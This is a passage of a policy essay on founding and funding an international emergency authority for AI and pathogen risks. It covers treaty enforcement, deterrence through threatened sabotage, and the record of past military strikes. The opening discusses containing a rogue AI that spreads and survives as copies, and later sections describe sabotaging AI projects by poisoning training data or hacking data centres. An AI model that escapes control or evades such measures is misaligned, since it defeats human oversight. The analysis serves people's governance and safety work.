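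| Shutting down the internet | stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | disruption of finance, public safety and industry | traffic finds other routes, and existing copies survive |
| Releasing a specialised AI | delete the rogue AI or use up its computing power | a second AI that might escape control | nobody knows whether it would beat a sophisticated opponent |

The electromagnetic pulse is the worst of these measures. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse might take 150 nuclear explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, so large data centres might survive while the power grid did not. The explosions would also look like a first strike to other nuclear states. Using the pulse makes sense only if it would hurt the AI more than it would hurt the people fighting it, which would be very hard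 to know in advance.

Shutting down the internet would do less permanent damage, but nobody has the power to do it. The network has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, which belong to many companies in many countries. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic without stopping it all. Turning off the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses might not stop a capable AI either, since the directory exists mainly for people's convenience. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and delete every copy without using the internet.

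Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, and that governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. His results depend partly on assuming that one country acts alone. An authority could arrange in advance for network operators in many countries to disconnect particular regions, and rehearse the procedure. This would make a partial shutdown more practical, though it would also give governments a convenient way to silence their opponents.

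He deliberately left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but he thinks they are likely to be critical. They would probably be the authority's best tools, because they do far less harm and officials can use them before they are certain the danger is real. Officials would have to act before the AI had spread widely.

### Can hardware controls work for AI?

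Many people doubt that nuclear-style controls suit AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that AI is a general-purpose technology in the hands of many private companies, whereas governments developed nuclear weapons. It also argues that the risks come more from AI's interaction with institutions and infrastructure than from any one technology or actor that a treaty could target.

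The Medicare breach supports this objection. An agent with an ordinary task and an internet connection did the damage by attacking a badly protected website. An inspector counting chips in the data centre would have seen nothing unusual.

An authority wouldn't have to supervise every use of AI to find the few data centres where somebody could train a model far beyond the current limit, because the most capable models still depend on scarce chips from a very narrow supply chain. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could tell these chips from those in smartphones by their large, fast memory. China is developing its own supply chain, which would make monitoring harder without its cooperation but would matter much less if it had joined the agreement.

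The reply is weaker for models that already exist, and better training methods weaken it further every year. A model can also solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer, so a limit on training doesn't prevent all of the improvement. But serving the same number of users then takes more chips, and Bollinger and colleagues point out that only a few cloud providers run the most capable models.

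Controlling hardware could therefore remain useful even if training became a poor measure of danger. The authority would then have to monitor how people run AI as well as how developers train it. A limit on running models could affect everyone who uses them, not just the few companies that do very large training runs.

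## How it could stop a state or laboratory that refuses

A laboratory that receives a closure order may keep operating, perhaps with its government's help. No international body has its own police or army, so the authority would depend on states to enforce its decisions. The table lists their options, roughly from mildest to most violent.

| Measure | Who can lawfully order it | Who carries it out | Main weakness |
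|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution or loss of a licence | the country where the laboratory is | its police, courts and regulators | fails if the government protects the laboratory |
| Export controls | each exporting country | customs officers and suppliers | the target may already have what it needs |
| Sanctions | any state for its own trade, the Security Council for everyone | banks, ports and companies | usually take years |
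| Seizure of equipment | the host country, or at sea the state where the ship is registered | police, coastguards or navies | needs consent or troops |
| Sabotage | usually nobody outside the host country | intelligence agencies | the victim may retaliate |
| Military force | the Security Council, or a state defending itself | national armed forces | may start a war |

### Courts, suppliers and sanctions

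A willing government can usually stop a laboratory without violence. In July 2019 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended research on dangerous pathogens at the army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems with how the laboratory decontaminated waste water. Work did not fully resume until the following spring.

In 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to ban non-state groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The authority could ask for a similar resolution on unlicensed viruses and training runs. The MIRI draft requires members to set penalties severe enough to deter forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues suggest members might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also cite a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which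 from 1994 kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful research. Paying 500 leading AI researchers as much as 10 million dollars a year each to do other work would cost 5 billion dollars a year, far less than a war would cost.

Export controls suit AI better than biology, because a country can't easily make its own advanced chips, while a laboratory can grow more of a virus from a single vial.

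Sanctions are slow. Iran accepted firm limits on its nuclear programme in July 2015, more than eight years after the first UN sanctions, and North Korea has tested five more nuclear bombs since the Security Council first imposed sanctions on it for testing one in 2006. The threat of sanctions might deter a state from starting a forbidden training run, but a large data centre could finish the run long before sanctions took effect.

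The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If a party complained of a serious violation, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An automatic rule can therefore produce a legally binding order even when some great powers oppose it, but it can't make them carry it out.

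Seizure works best while the equipment is in transit, because seizing chips already inside a hostile country means an invasion or a commando raid. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Italy, where officials found uranium centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, and gave up its weapons programme that December.

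### The law on striking first

The UN Charter provides for states to put troops at the Security Council's disposal to enforce its decisions under Chapter VII, but no state ever signed the necessary agreement. The Council therefore invites states to volunteer, as it did before the 1991 war to free Kuwait. Even a decision that escaped the veto would go unenforced if no capable state offered to act.

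Without the Council's permission, the main legal ground for force is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this literally. Others allow a state to strike first if an attack is imminent, and cite the standard set by the American secretary of state Daniel Webster after British forces destroyed an American steamer, the *Caroline*, in 1837. The need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the Bush administration went much further and claimed a right to act against threats whose time and place were still uncertain.

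Most governments reject that claim. A panel of statesmen and diplomats advising the UN in 2004 accepted that a state may use force against an imminent attack, but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Security Council. The panel reasoned that allowing one state to attack whenever it foresees a danger would allow every state to do the same.

Article XII of the MIRI draft relies on Article 51, on the grounds that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But "imminently" in the draft refers to the start of forbidden activities, not to an attack. This is very far from Webster's standard, because a member could bomb a data centre before a training run had begun, possibly years before anyone could build a superintelligence, even if the owner had no wish to attack anybody.

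The best reply is that the usual standard makes no sense for a superintelligence that could defeat any attempt to stop it, because the last chance to act would come before it existed. Britain and the United States already argue that whether an attack is imminent depends partly on whether the state will have another chance to defend itself. Extending that argument to a superintelligence that does not yet exist would still be a large change in the law. The members could not make that change alone, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties and a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it.

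States could more plausibly consent in advance to action on their own territory. Members of the African Union have done something similar by giving the Union a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still dispute whether the Union would need the Security Council's approval to use force.

### Protective Actions

Article XII lets any member take Protective Actions against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement. These can include hacking, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft sets these conditions:

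- There must be credible evidence that the target is doing forbidden work aimed at superintelligence, or is about to.
- Except in urgent cases, milder measures must come first, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".
- The attacker may not use it to annex territory, change a government or take resources.
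- As soon as security permits, the attacker must publicly explain its purpose, name the targets and say what would make it stop.
- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the work has ended, when somebody verifies that the target has surrendered or destroyed the equipment, or when the attacker itself decides that the threat is over.
- Other members may not retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

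The Executive Council can recommend an attack after finding a violation, but the authority does not order the attack or carry it out. Members need not wait for the Council's opinion before acting. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks it must do to survive, but they hope members will wait for a ruling if the process takes only hours or days.

If the Council's review afterwards finds an attack unjustified, the Council can demand extra monitoring of the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions against it. The consensus rule makes such a finding against the United States or China unlikely. The treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses majority voting, so a single great power could not block a finding against itself, though it could ignore the finding.

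The public statement is probably the most useful of the conditions, because the target learns from it how to end the attack. A government would have a reason to surrender its chips if it knew the bombing would stop once inspectors had counted them. But the phrase "as soon as security permits" could allow a state that used sabotage to delay its statement for years. The United States and Israel have still not officially admitted to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010.

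The ban on retaliation is much weaker. A state outside the agreement never accepted the ban, and a member under attack could say that the evidence was poor or the attack excessive. If American missiles hit a Chinese data centre, China would have to hold back because of a treaty that the United States was accusing it of breaking. Few governments would hold back, and one with nuclear weapons could use them in response.

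Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They think either might still take the risk if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Each government would then fear for its survival and have little time to check the evidence. Article XII might help the two governments talk, but it probably would not stop them from using force. It is more likely to be used against weaker states, which would notice that the rules applied mainly to them.

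Scher and colleagues argue that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken, and that stating it openly makes deterrence clearer and lets negotiators set limits on it. That seems right for states that fear an attack, but stating the threat may also make the agreement harder to sign.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Threats might deter a state even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one great power tried to build a superintelligence for itself, the others would expect domination or disaster, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no power would have much reason to start one. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear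 stalemate of the Cold War.

Attackers would begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or bribe insiders to tamper with the model. If that failed, they could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would be a later step, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think would probably be unnecessary. A state could bury its data centres to protect them, but the three estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

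Training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage is easy to disguise as an ordinary fault. But disguised sabotage is a weaker deterrent, because engineers who think they have a software bug will fix it and try again.

Mazarr, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, raises more basic objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He also expects progress to come in many small steps, with no obvious moment to attack. Finally, he argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first.

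Better computer security could make the problem worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to enforce the stalemate. Projects may well become that resistant, because each country needs good security to protect its models from theft.

The MIRI draft answers part of Mazarr's criticism. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is an obvious line, though somewhat arbitrary, and inspectors can help establish who has crossed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that for a regime of threatened sabotage to be stable, each side would need to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. An authority could help each side see the other's work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would help states demand them.

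Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. His plan avoids the worst danger of MAIM, but he also recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities so that nobody can disable them. This would make it much harder for any inspectorate to find the facilities and count their chips.

### What force has achieved

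Scher and colleagues cite several attacks as precedents for Protective Actions. The table includes these attacks, along with Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor and the war of 2026.

| Attack | What it destroyed | Estimated delay | Inspectors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | an unfinished reactor | Israeli planners expected 3–5 years | visits to declared sites continued but missed a secret programme |
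| Iraq, December 1998 | about 100 military and weapons-related targets, many only damaged | 1–2 years for missiles, according to the Pentagon | weapons inspectors stayed out for almost four years |
| Stuxnet, about 2010 | roughly 1,000 centrifuges | from almost nothing to about 2 years | access continued |
| Iran, June 2025 | three enrichment plants, destroyed or badly damaged | from a few months to about 2 years | no access to the bombed sites |
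| Iran, from February 2026 | military targets, leaders and some nuclear sites | hard to separate from the 2025 damage | still no access to those sites |

Supporters of force most often cite Israel's air raid on Osirak, a French-built reactor in Iraq. The raid destroyed the reactor before it started up, and Iraq never replaced it. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Research by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein began a serious secret programme to enrich uranium afterwards. Enrichment was a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but inspectors did not discover the programme until after the 1991 war. The raid probably delayed a bomb at first, but then made Iraq more determined to get one.

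Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor is a better example of success, because Syria apparently never rebuilt it. A strike works best when it hits one large building that the target can't replace.

In December 1998 American and British forces bombed Iraq for four days because it was obstructing inspections. The bombing may have delayed Iraq's missile development by a year or two. But the inspectors left just before the attack and did not return until November 2002, and in the meantime outsiders lost most of their ability to check what Iraq was doing. That made exaggerated fears about its weapons harder to refute, which helped lead to a much larger war.

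The Stuxnet worm killed nobody, and inspectors stayed in Iran. They could see Iran removing large numbers of centrifuges, so outsiders had some idea of the damage. Iran soon replaced the machines, and some analysts think the worm barely slowed its nuclear programme. For an authority that values knowing about a programme as much as delaying it, sabotage has a clear advantage over bombing, at least if the target doesn't respond by expelling inspectors.

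#### Iran since June 2025

The strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage, but American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months, in an early intelligence assessment, to about two years, according to the Pentagon. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said that Iran could start enriching again within months.

The uranium is a bigger worry than the buildings. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency says Iran has 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which Grossi said could be enough for as many as 10 bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they haven't been able to since the bombing. Iran had also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began. The agency still doesn't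 know exactly where the plant is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

Little had changed by the end of 2026. On 19 November, Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Grossi had told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

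Iran replies that it can't discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it again. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026), from Iranian state media, reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that blaming Iran for the disruption reverses cause and effect. Iran has an obvious interest in saying this, but its fear is not absurd, since an inspection report on what survived the bombing would also serve as a list of targets.

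Military threats seem more effective at getting inspectors into a country before an attack than after it. In Iraq in 2002, the threat of invasion made inspections easier because cooperating seemed to offer a way to avoid war. Iran had already been bombed, and cooperation no longer offered it much protection.

The second war, which began on 28 February 2026, also shows how hard it is to keep force within limits like those in Article XII. The Associated Press reports that American and Israeli attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command centres, air defences and missile sites. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in June American officials described a draft memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive some sanctions. Five months later, inspectors still could not confirm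 where the uranium was.

Under the 2015 agreement, Iran sent abroad about 98 percent of its enriched uranium, and the time it would have needed to produce enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors could visit its enrichment plants daily. The agreement began to break down when the United States left it in 2018, so it wasn't a permanent solution either, but other governments knew much more about Iran's programme while it was in force than they did after the bombing.

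### Bombing a data centre or a pathogen laboratory

Large data centres are easy to hit. Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war, and the sites were still offline in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers had lost data permanently. These customers were running ordinary businesses, as would many who relied on a data centre that also trained a forbidden model.

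The attack would have to destroy nearly all of a state's chips to gain much time. A state using 100,000 H100s, for example, would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days.

| Chips destroyed | Chips left | Time for the same run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 50% | 50,000 | 23 days |
| 90% | 10,000 | 4 months |
| 99% | 1,000 | just over 3 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips or more, so a state might finish the training run in four months even if its enemies destroyed every data centre they knew about. A strike after training would achieve even less, because the finished model fits on a portable drive and, like Iran's uranium, could survive the destruction of the building where it was made.

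Bombing is even less suitable for biological laboratories. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa factory in Khartoum, which American officials had linked to chemical weapons on the basis of a soil sample. They never produced convincing proof, and the factory had made a large share of Sudan's medicines. Bombing a laboratory that did hold a dangerous virus might be more dangerous than bombing one that didn't, because the explosion could break open a freezer without heating all the samples enough to destroy the virus, and infected staff might flee into the nearest city.

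Trained teams would have to surround the laboratory, quarantine its staff and destroy the cultures on site. This work is slow and needs the host government's consent. In 2002, with Uzbekistan's permission, an American-led team spent about three months neutralising anthrax that the Soviet army had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. An authority could keep such teams ready for governments that want to close a dangerous laboratory but don't know how to do it safely.

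## How the authority could be founded, joined and paid for

Governments could create the authority in at least five ways.

| Route | Whose consent it needs | Effect on states that stay out | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty | every state it binds | almost none | the nuclear test ban treaty, open since 1996 and still not in force |
| Organ of the Security Council | nine of 15 members, with no veto | UN members must obey the Council's binding decisions anyway | UNSCOM, about five weeks after the fighting stopped in 1991 |
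| Framework convention with protocols | each state, separately for each protocol | trade limits, if a protocol has them | the ozone convention of 1985 and its protocol of 1987 |
| American–Chinese coalition | the United States and China, then each newcomer | possible loss of chip supplies, and threats of force | the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which grew out of identical American and Soviet drafts in 1967 |
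| Separate agencies with an emergency procedure | the agencies' existing members | no new duties | the UN Ebola mission, two days after the Secretary-General proposed it in 2014 |

### A treaty or a Security Council resolution

A treaty ratified by every state would give the authority the firmest legal basis, but ratification could take decades. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Its preparatory commission has still built a network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but nobody can inspect a suspected test site under the treaty until it is in force. The authority could start in the same way, with analysts and incident reports, while states negotiated over inspections.

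The Security Council could act much faster. The UN Charter lets it set up subsidiary bodies, and every UN member has promised to carry out its binding decisions, so a country could not become a haven just by declining to join. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council ordered all states to cut off money to terrorists, and it set up a committee to monitor their compliance.

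A permanent member of the UN Security Council would probably veto any body that could inspect its own laboratories, and might close one that embarrassed an ally. In 2015 the Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia repeatedly vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and it closed the next month. A mandate with no end date would be safer, because any permanent member could then veto the authority's abolition.

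### A framework convention

A framework convention divides the negotiation into parts. States first agree on aims and a forum, then write separate protocols on particular problems, so a dispute over one protocol need not hold up the others. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose such a convention with three aims: to share AI's benefits, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it legitimately. At first it would have little more than a conference of its members. The first protocol, on AI safety, would sort AI systems into four tiers:

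| Risk to the world | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | no common restrictions |
| Manageable | developers and users need a licence that meets global standards |
| Tolerable | only a joint international laboratory may build and run the system |
| Unacceptable | nobody may build it until better safeguards exist |

The protocol would also need a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a body to settle disputes. The joint laboratory would have much the same role as MAGIC. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues think it should eventually apply to all states.

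They leave the boundaries between the tiers to politicians and suggest looking at other industries for guidance. Nuclear plants, for example, typically have to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. That would be a lax standard for an existential risk, because nobody could improve the rules after an existential catastrophe. Ten AI systems that each carried a yearly risk of one in 10,000 would together have a roughly 10 percent chance of causing such a catastrophe within a century.

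Earlier framework conventions have had very different results. The ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, and every UN member eventually joined. The protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, which gave reluctant states a reason to sign. The 1992 climate convention took five years to produce the Kyoto Protocol, which came into force more than seven years later. The United States never ratified Kyoto, and in January 2026 it announced that it would leave the convention itself. AI chips are like the ozone chemicals in that only a few companies make them. The comparison is limited because industry had substitutes for the chemicals within a few years, while nobody has a harmless substitute for a superintelligence.

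### Clubs that control trade

A smaller group of states could start the authority without waiting for the rest, then put those that stay outside at a disadvantage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor the largest training runs and help members benefit from AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. Only a handful of countries make the chips or the machines that produce them, so few governments would have to agree.

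The threat is serious because a country that left the agency could keep its old chips but would fall behind as they soon went out of date. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start a register, and estimates that these chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so the scheme would not affect ordinary electronics.

He expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of rivalry, Chinese anger at existing export controls and fears of spying. This would make the agency easier to found but leave out one of the two countries that matter most. In 2024 he thought an independent Chinese chip industry was years, if not decades, away. Denying chips to China gives China a stronger reason to build that industry, and each advance there weakens the main threat the agency can make. The MIRI draft includes China from the start but cannot take effect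 until the United States and China both agree.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether a country's laws met minimum standards and whether its regulators enforced them. National regulators would do the inspecting, so foreigners would learn fewer commercial secrets. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products made with the help of uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

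Countries already press one another to meet international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and the United States can ban the airlines of a country that falls short. A club can also put heavy pressure on outsiders without a treaty or an army. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has about 40 members but sets standards for some 200 jurisdictions. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated that being on its "grey list" reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

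Trager and colleagues would also require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could get a certificate. Punishment for violators would then be automatic, so a government would need political will to prevent it, whereas normally political will is needed to impose it. The arrangement could still collapse if a large market left.

Customs officers can also identify a foreign airliner more easily than a product made with an uncertified AI system. The plan excludes military AI, so a government could escape the rules by moving its most dangerous project into the defence ministry. The plan is much better suited to regulating ordinary commercial developers than the secret state projects that an emergency authority would fear most. Biology has no equally good bottleneck, though members could refuse to sell DNA synthesis machines to countries that do not require a licence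 to use them.

### One body or several

The least ambitious route would leave the WHO, the IAEA and the OPCW as they are, create an agency for AI, and agree in advance how they would work together in a crisis. In 2021, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed something similar, an Emergency Platform that would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and scientists for a limited period during a global shock. His 2023 policy brief listed pandemics, releases of a biological agent, severe cyberattacks and unforeseen disasters among the possible triggers. The Secretary-General would convene the platform, but it would have no standing staff and could not override any government. Some states still objected, and the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, asked the Secretary-General only to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing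 authorities.

A single authority would be better at noticing dangers that no existing body is clearly responsible for. In December 2024, for example, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life and which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Nobody has made one. Trying to make one isn't obviously the WHO's business, because it is not an outbreak, and bans on biological weapons might not cover a scientist who did it out of curiosity. Assessing AI that helps people design pathogens also requires analysts who understand both AI and biology.

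Inspection, however, needs separate bodies, because reading an AI training log takes different expertise from inspecting a pathogen laboratory. The Security Council recognised this in Iraq, where it gave nuclear sites to the IAEA and the rest to UNSCOM. Dividing the work also gives each director less power.

Separate bodies are not automatically more reliable, however. Suppose a political dispute or lack of money paralyses each body in one year out of ten. A single authority would leave both AI and biology unguarded in 10 percent of years. Two independent bodies would leave both unguarded in only 1 percent of years, but would leave at least one unguarded in 19 percent. Because the aim is to prevent even one catastrophe, splitting the authority gains nothing by this measure.

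The better argument for having several bodies is that states sometimes leave them. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, mainly over its handling of COVID-19 and the size of the American contribution. If the WHO had also been inspecting data centres, the same dispute would have ended American cooperation on AI. The best arrangement is therefore probably a small shared office for analysis, separate inspectorates, and an emergency procedure that they rehearse together.

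### Staff and money

Existing bodies give some idea of what this would cost. These are approximate figures from 2025 and 2026.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 2,500 | more than 400 million euros, plus voluntary contributions |
| OPCW | 500 | 83 million euros |
| WHO | 7,000, after deep cuts | 2.1 billion dollars |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 4 | 2 million dollars, including the treaty's meetings |

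The IAEA spends only a little over a third of its regular budget on nuclear inspections. The IAEA and the OPCW each spend about 165,000 euros a year per employee, or a little under 200,000 dollars. The estimate below rounds this up to 200,000 and assumes that an inspector can spend 25 weeks a year in the field and needs one colleague at headquarters.

| Function | Assumption | Staff | Cost per year (million dollars) |
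|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and warning | includes 40 million dollars for satellite images and sewage sequencing | 300 | 100 |
| AI inspections | 2,000 data centres, each with four one-week visits a year by three people | 1,920 | 384 |
| Laboratory inspections | 10,000 laboratories, each with a one-week visit every two years by four people | 1,600 | 320 |
| Outbreak response | includes 100 million dollars for mobile laboratories and transport | 1,000 | 300 |
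| AI emergency desk | open day and night | 200 | 40 |
| Management, law and appeals | | 400 | 80 |
| Total | | 5,420 | 1,224 |

The total is about 1.2 billion dollars a year, or 15 cents for each person on Earth, roughly a thousandth of the cost of Bostrom's Panopticon. It excludes standby vaccine factories and any use of force. The most uncertain assumption is how closely the authority has to watch data centres. Keeping two inspectors at each of the 2,000 sites around the clock would take about 20,000 people and cost 4 billion dollars, so reliable remote monitoring would be worth a large investment.

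The sum is small for governments, but they don't always pay. The OPCW's recent shortfall, a quarter of its budget, came from unpaid American dues. When the United States left the WHO, it owed about 260 million dollars in dues. The WHO had already cut its planned budget for 2026–2027 from 5.3 billion dollars to 4.2 billion. If the authority used the UN's scale of contributions, the United States would owe 22 percent of the authority's income and China 20 percent, so either could cause a crisis by not paying.

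A levy on AI chips would be steadier. Members of the International Maritime Organization already pay mostly according to the tonnage of the ships on their registers. Nvidia's data-centre sales came to about 115 billion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, so a 1 percent levy on those sales alone would nearly have covered the estimate. But the authority would then earn more when the industry grew, giving it a bad incentive, since it might have to shrink the industry. An endowment of about 30 billion dollars would provide a steady income without that incentive if it yielded 4 percent a year, though raising that much at once would be hard.

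### The politics at the end of 2026

Most of these routes need American consent, and the United States opposes international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that his country would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). That month he also brought together leading technology executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

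China sounds more willing than the United States to accept international oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes it as not opposed to such oversight within the UN framework. China risks little by taking this position while the United States refuses, and has not promised to admit inspectors by taking it.

On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that these risks fall within the Council's mandate because AI makes dangerous knowledge of cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Kratsios warned against any "drift toward global governance".

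The experts and executives who spoke to the Council focused on smaller steps. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels for warning governments about new threats. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and developing ways to verify them.

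Narrow agreements seem possible despite American opposition to "global governance". The Center on International Cooperation also mentions a limited deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, which is far less than an inspectorate but suggests that the two powers can still bargain.

Other governments are pushing for something broader. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all countries, met in July 2026. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. On 23 November he and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked states to agree on a framework within a year and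 set up credible, independent oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot evaluate AI systems themselves.

The next day he told the Security Council that the companies must also be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to meet the deadline. A year is very little time for a treaty. It might be enough for a voluntary framework, but its oversight would depend on the cooperation of the companies with the most capable models, which are mostly American.

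Two proposals made in Bridgetown might work without the United States. Mottley wanted sellers of access to AI models to be required to let the buying country cut off a model in an emergency. President Emmanuel Macron of France said that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. According to allAfrica, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders have signed the call. Barbados is too small a market to impose terms on OpenAI, but the European Union is large enough. But market rules mainly affect products on sale, so they would do little about a dangerous system that a company used only inside its own laboratory.

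The United States has moved away from international rules on biology too. Besides leaving the WHO, it rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. It remains a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, so biological inspections that cover American laboratories may be easier to add under that treaty than through the WHO.

### Would a global regulator be workable or wise?

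Some critics would oppose a global regulator even if governments were willing to create one. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) calls the idea "both unwise and unlikely to work". He thinks it would fail because no country will give up AI while its rivals advance, and because computer code is much harder to track than uranium. He accepts that the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than it had in the 1980s, but points out that nobody knows how much of the decline is due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of building bombs.

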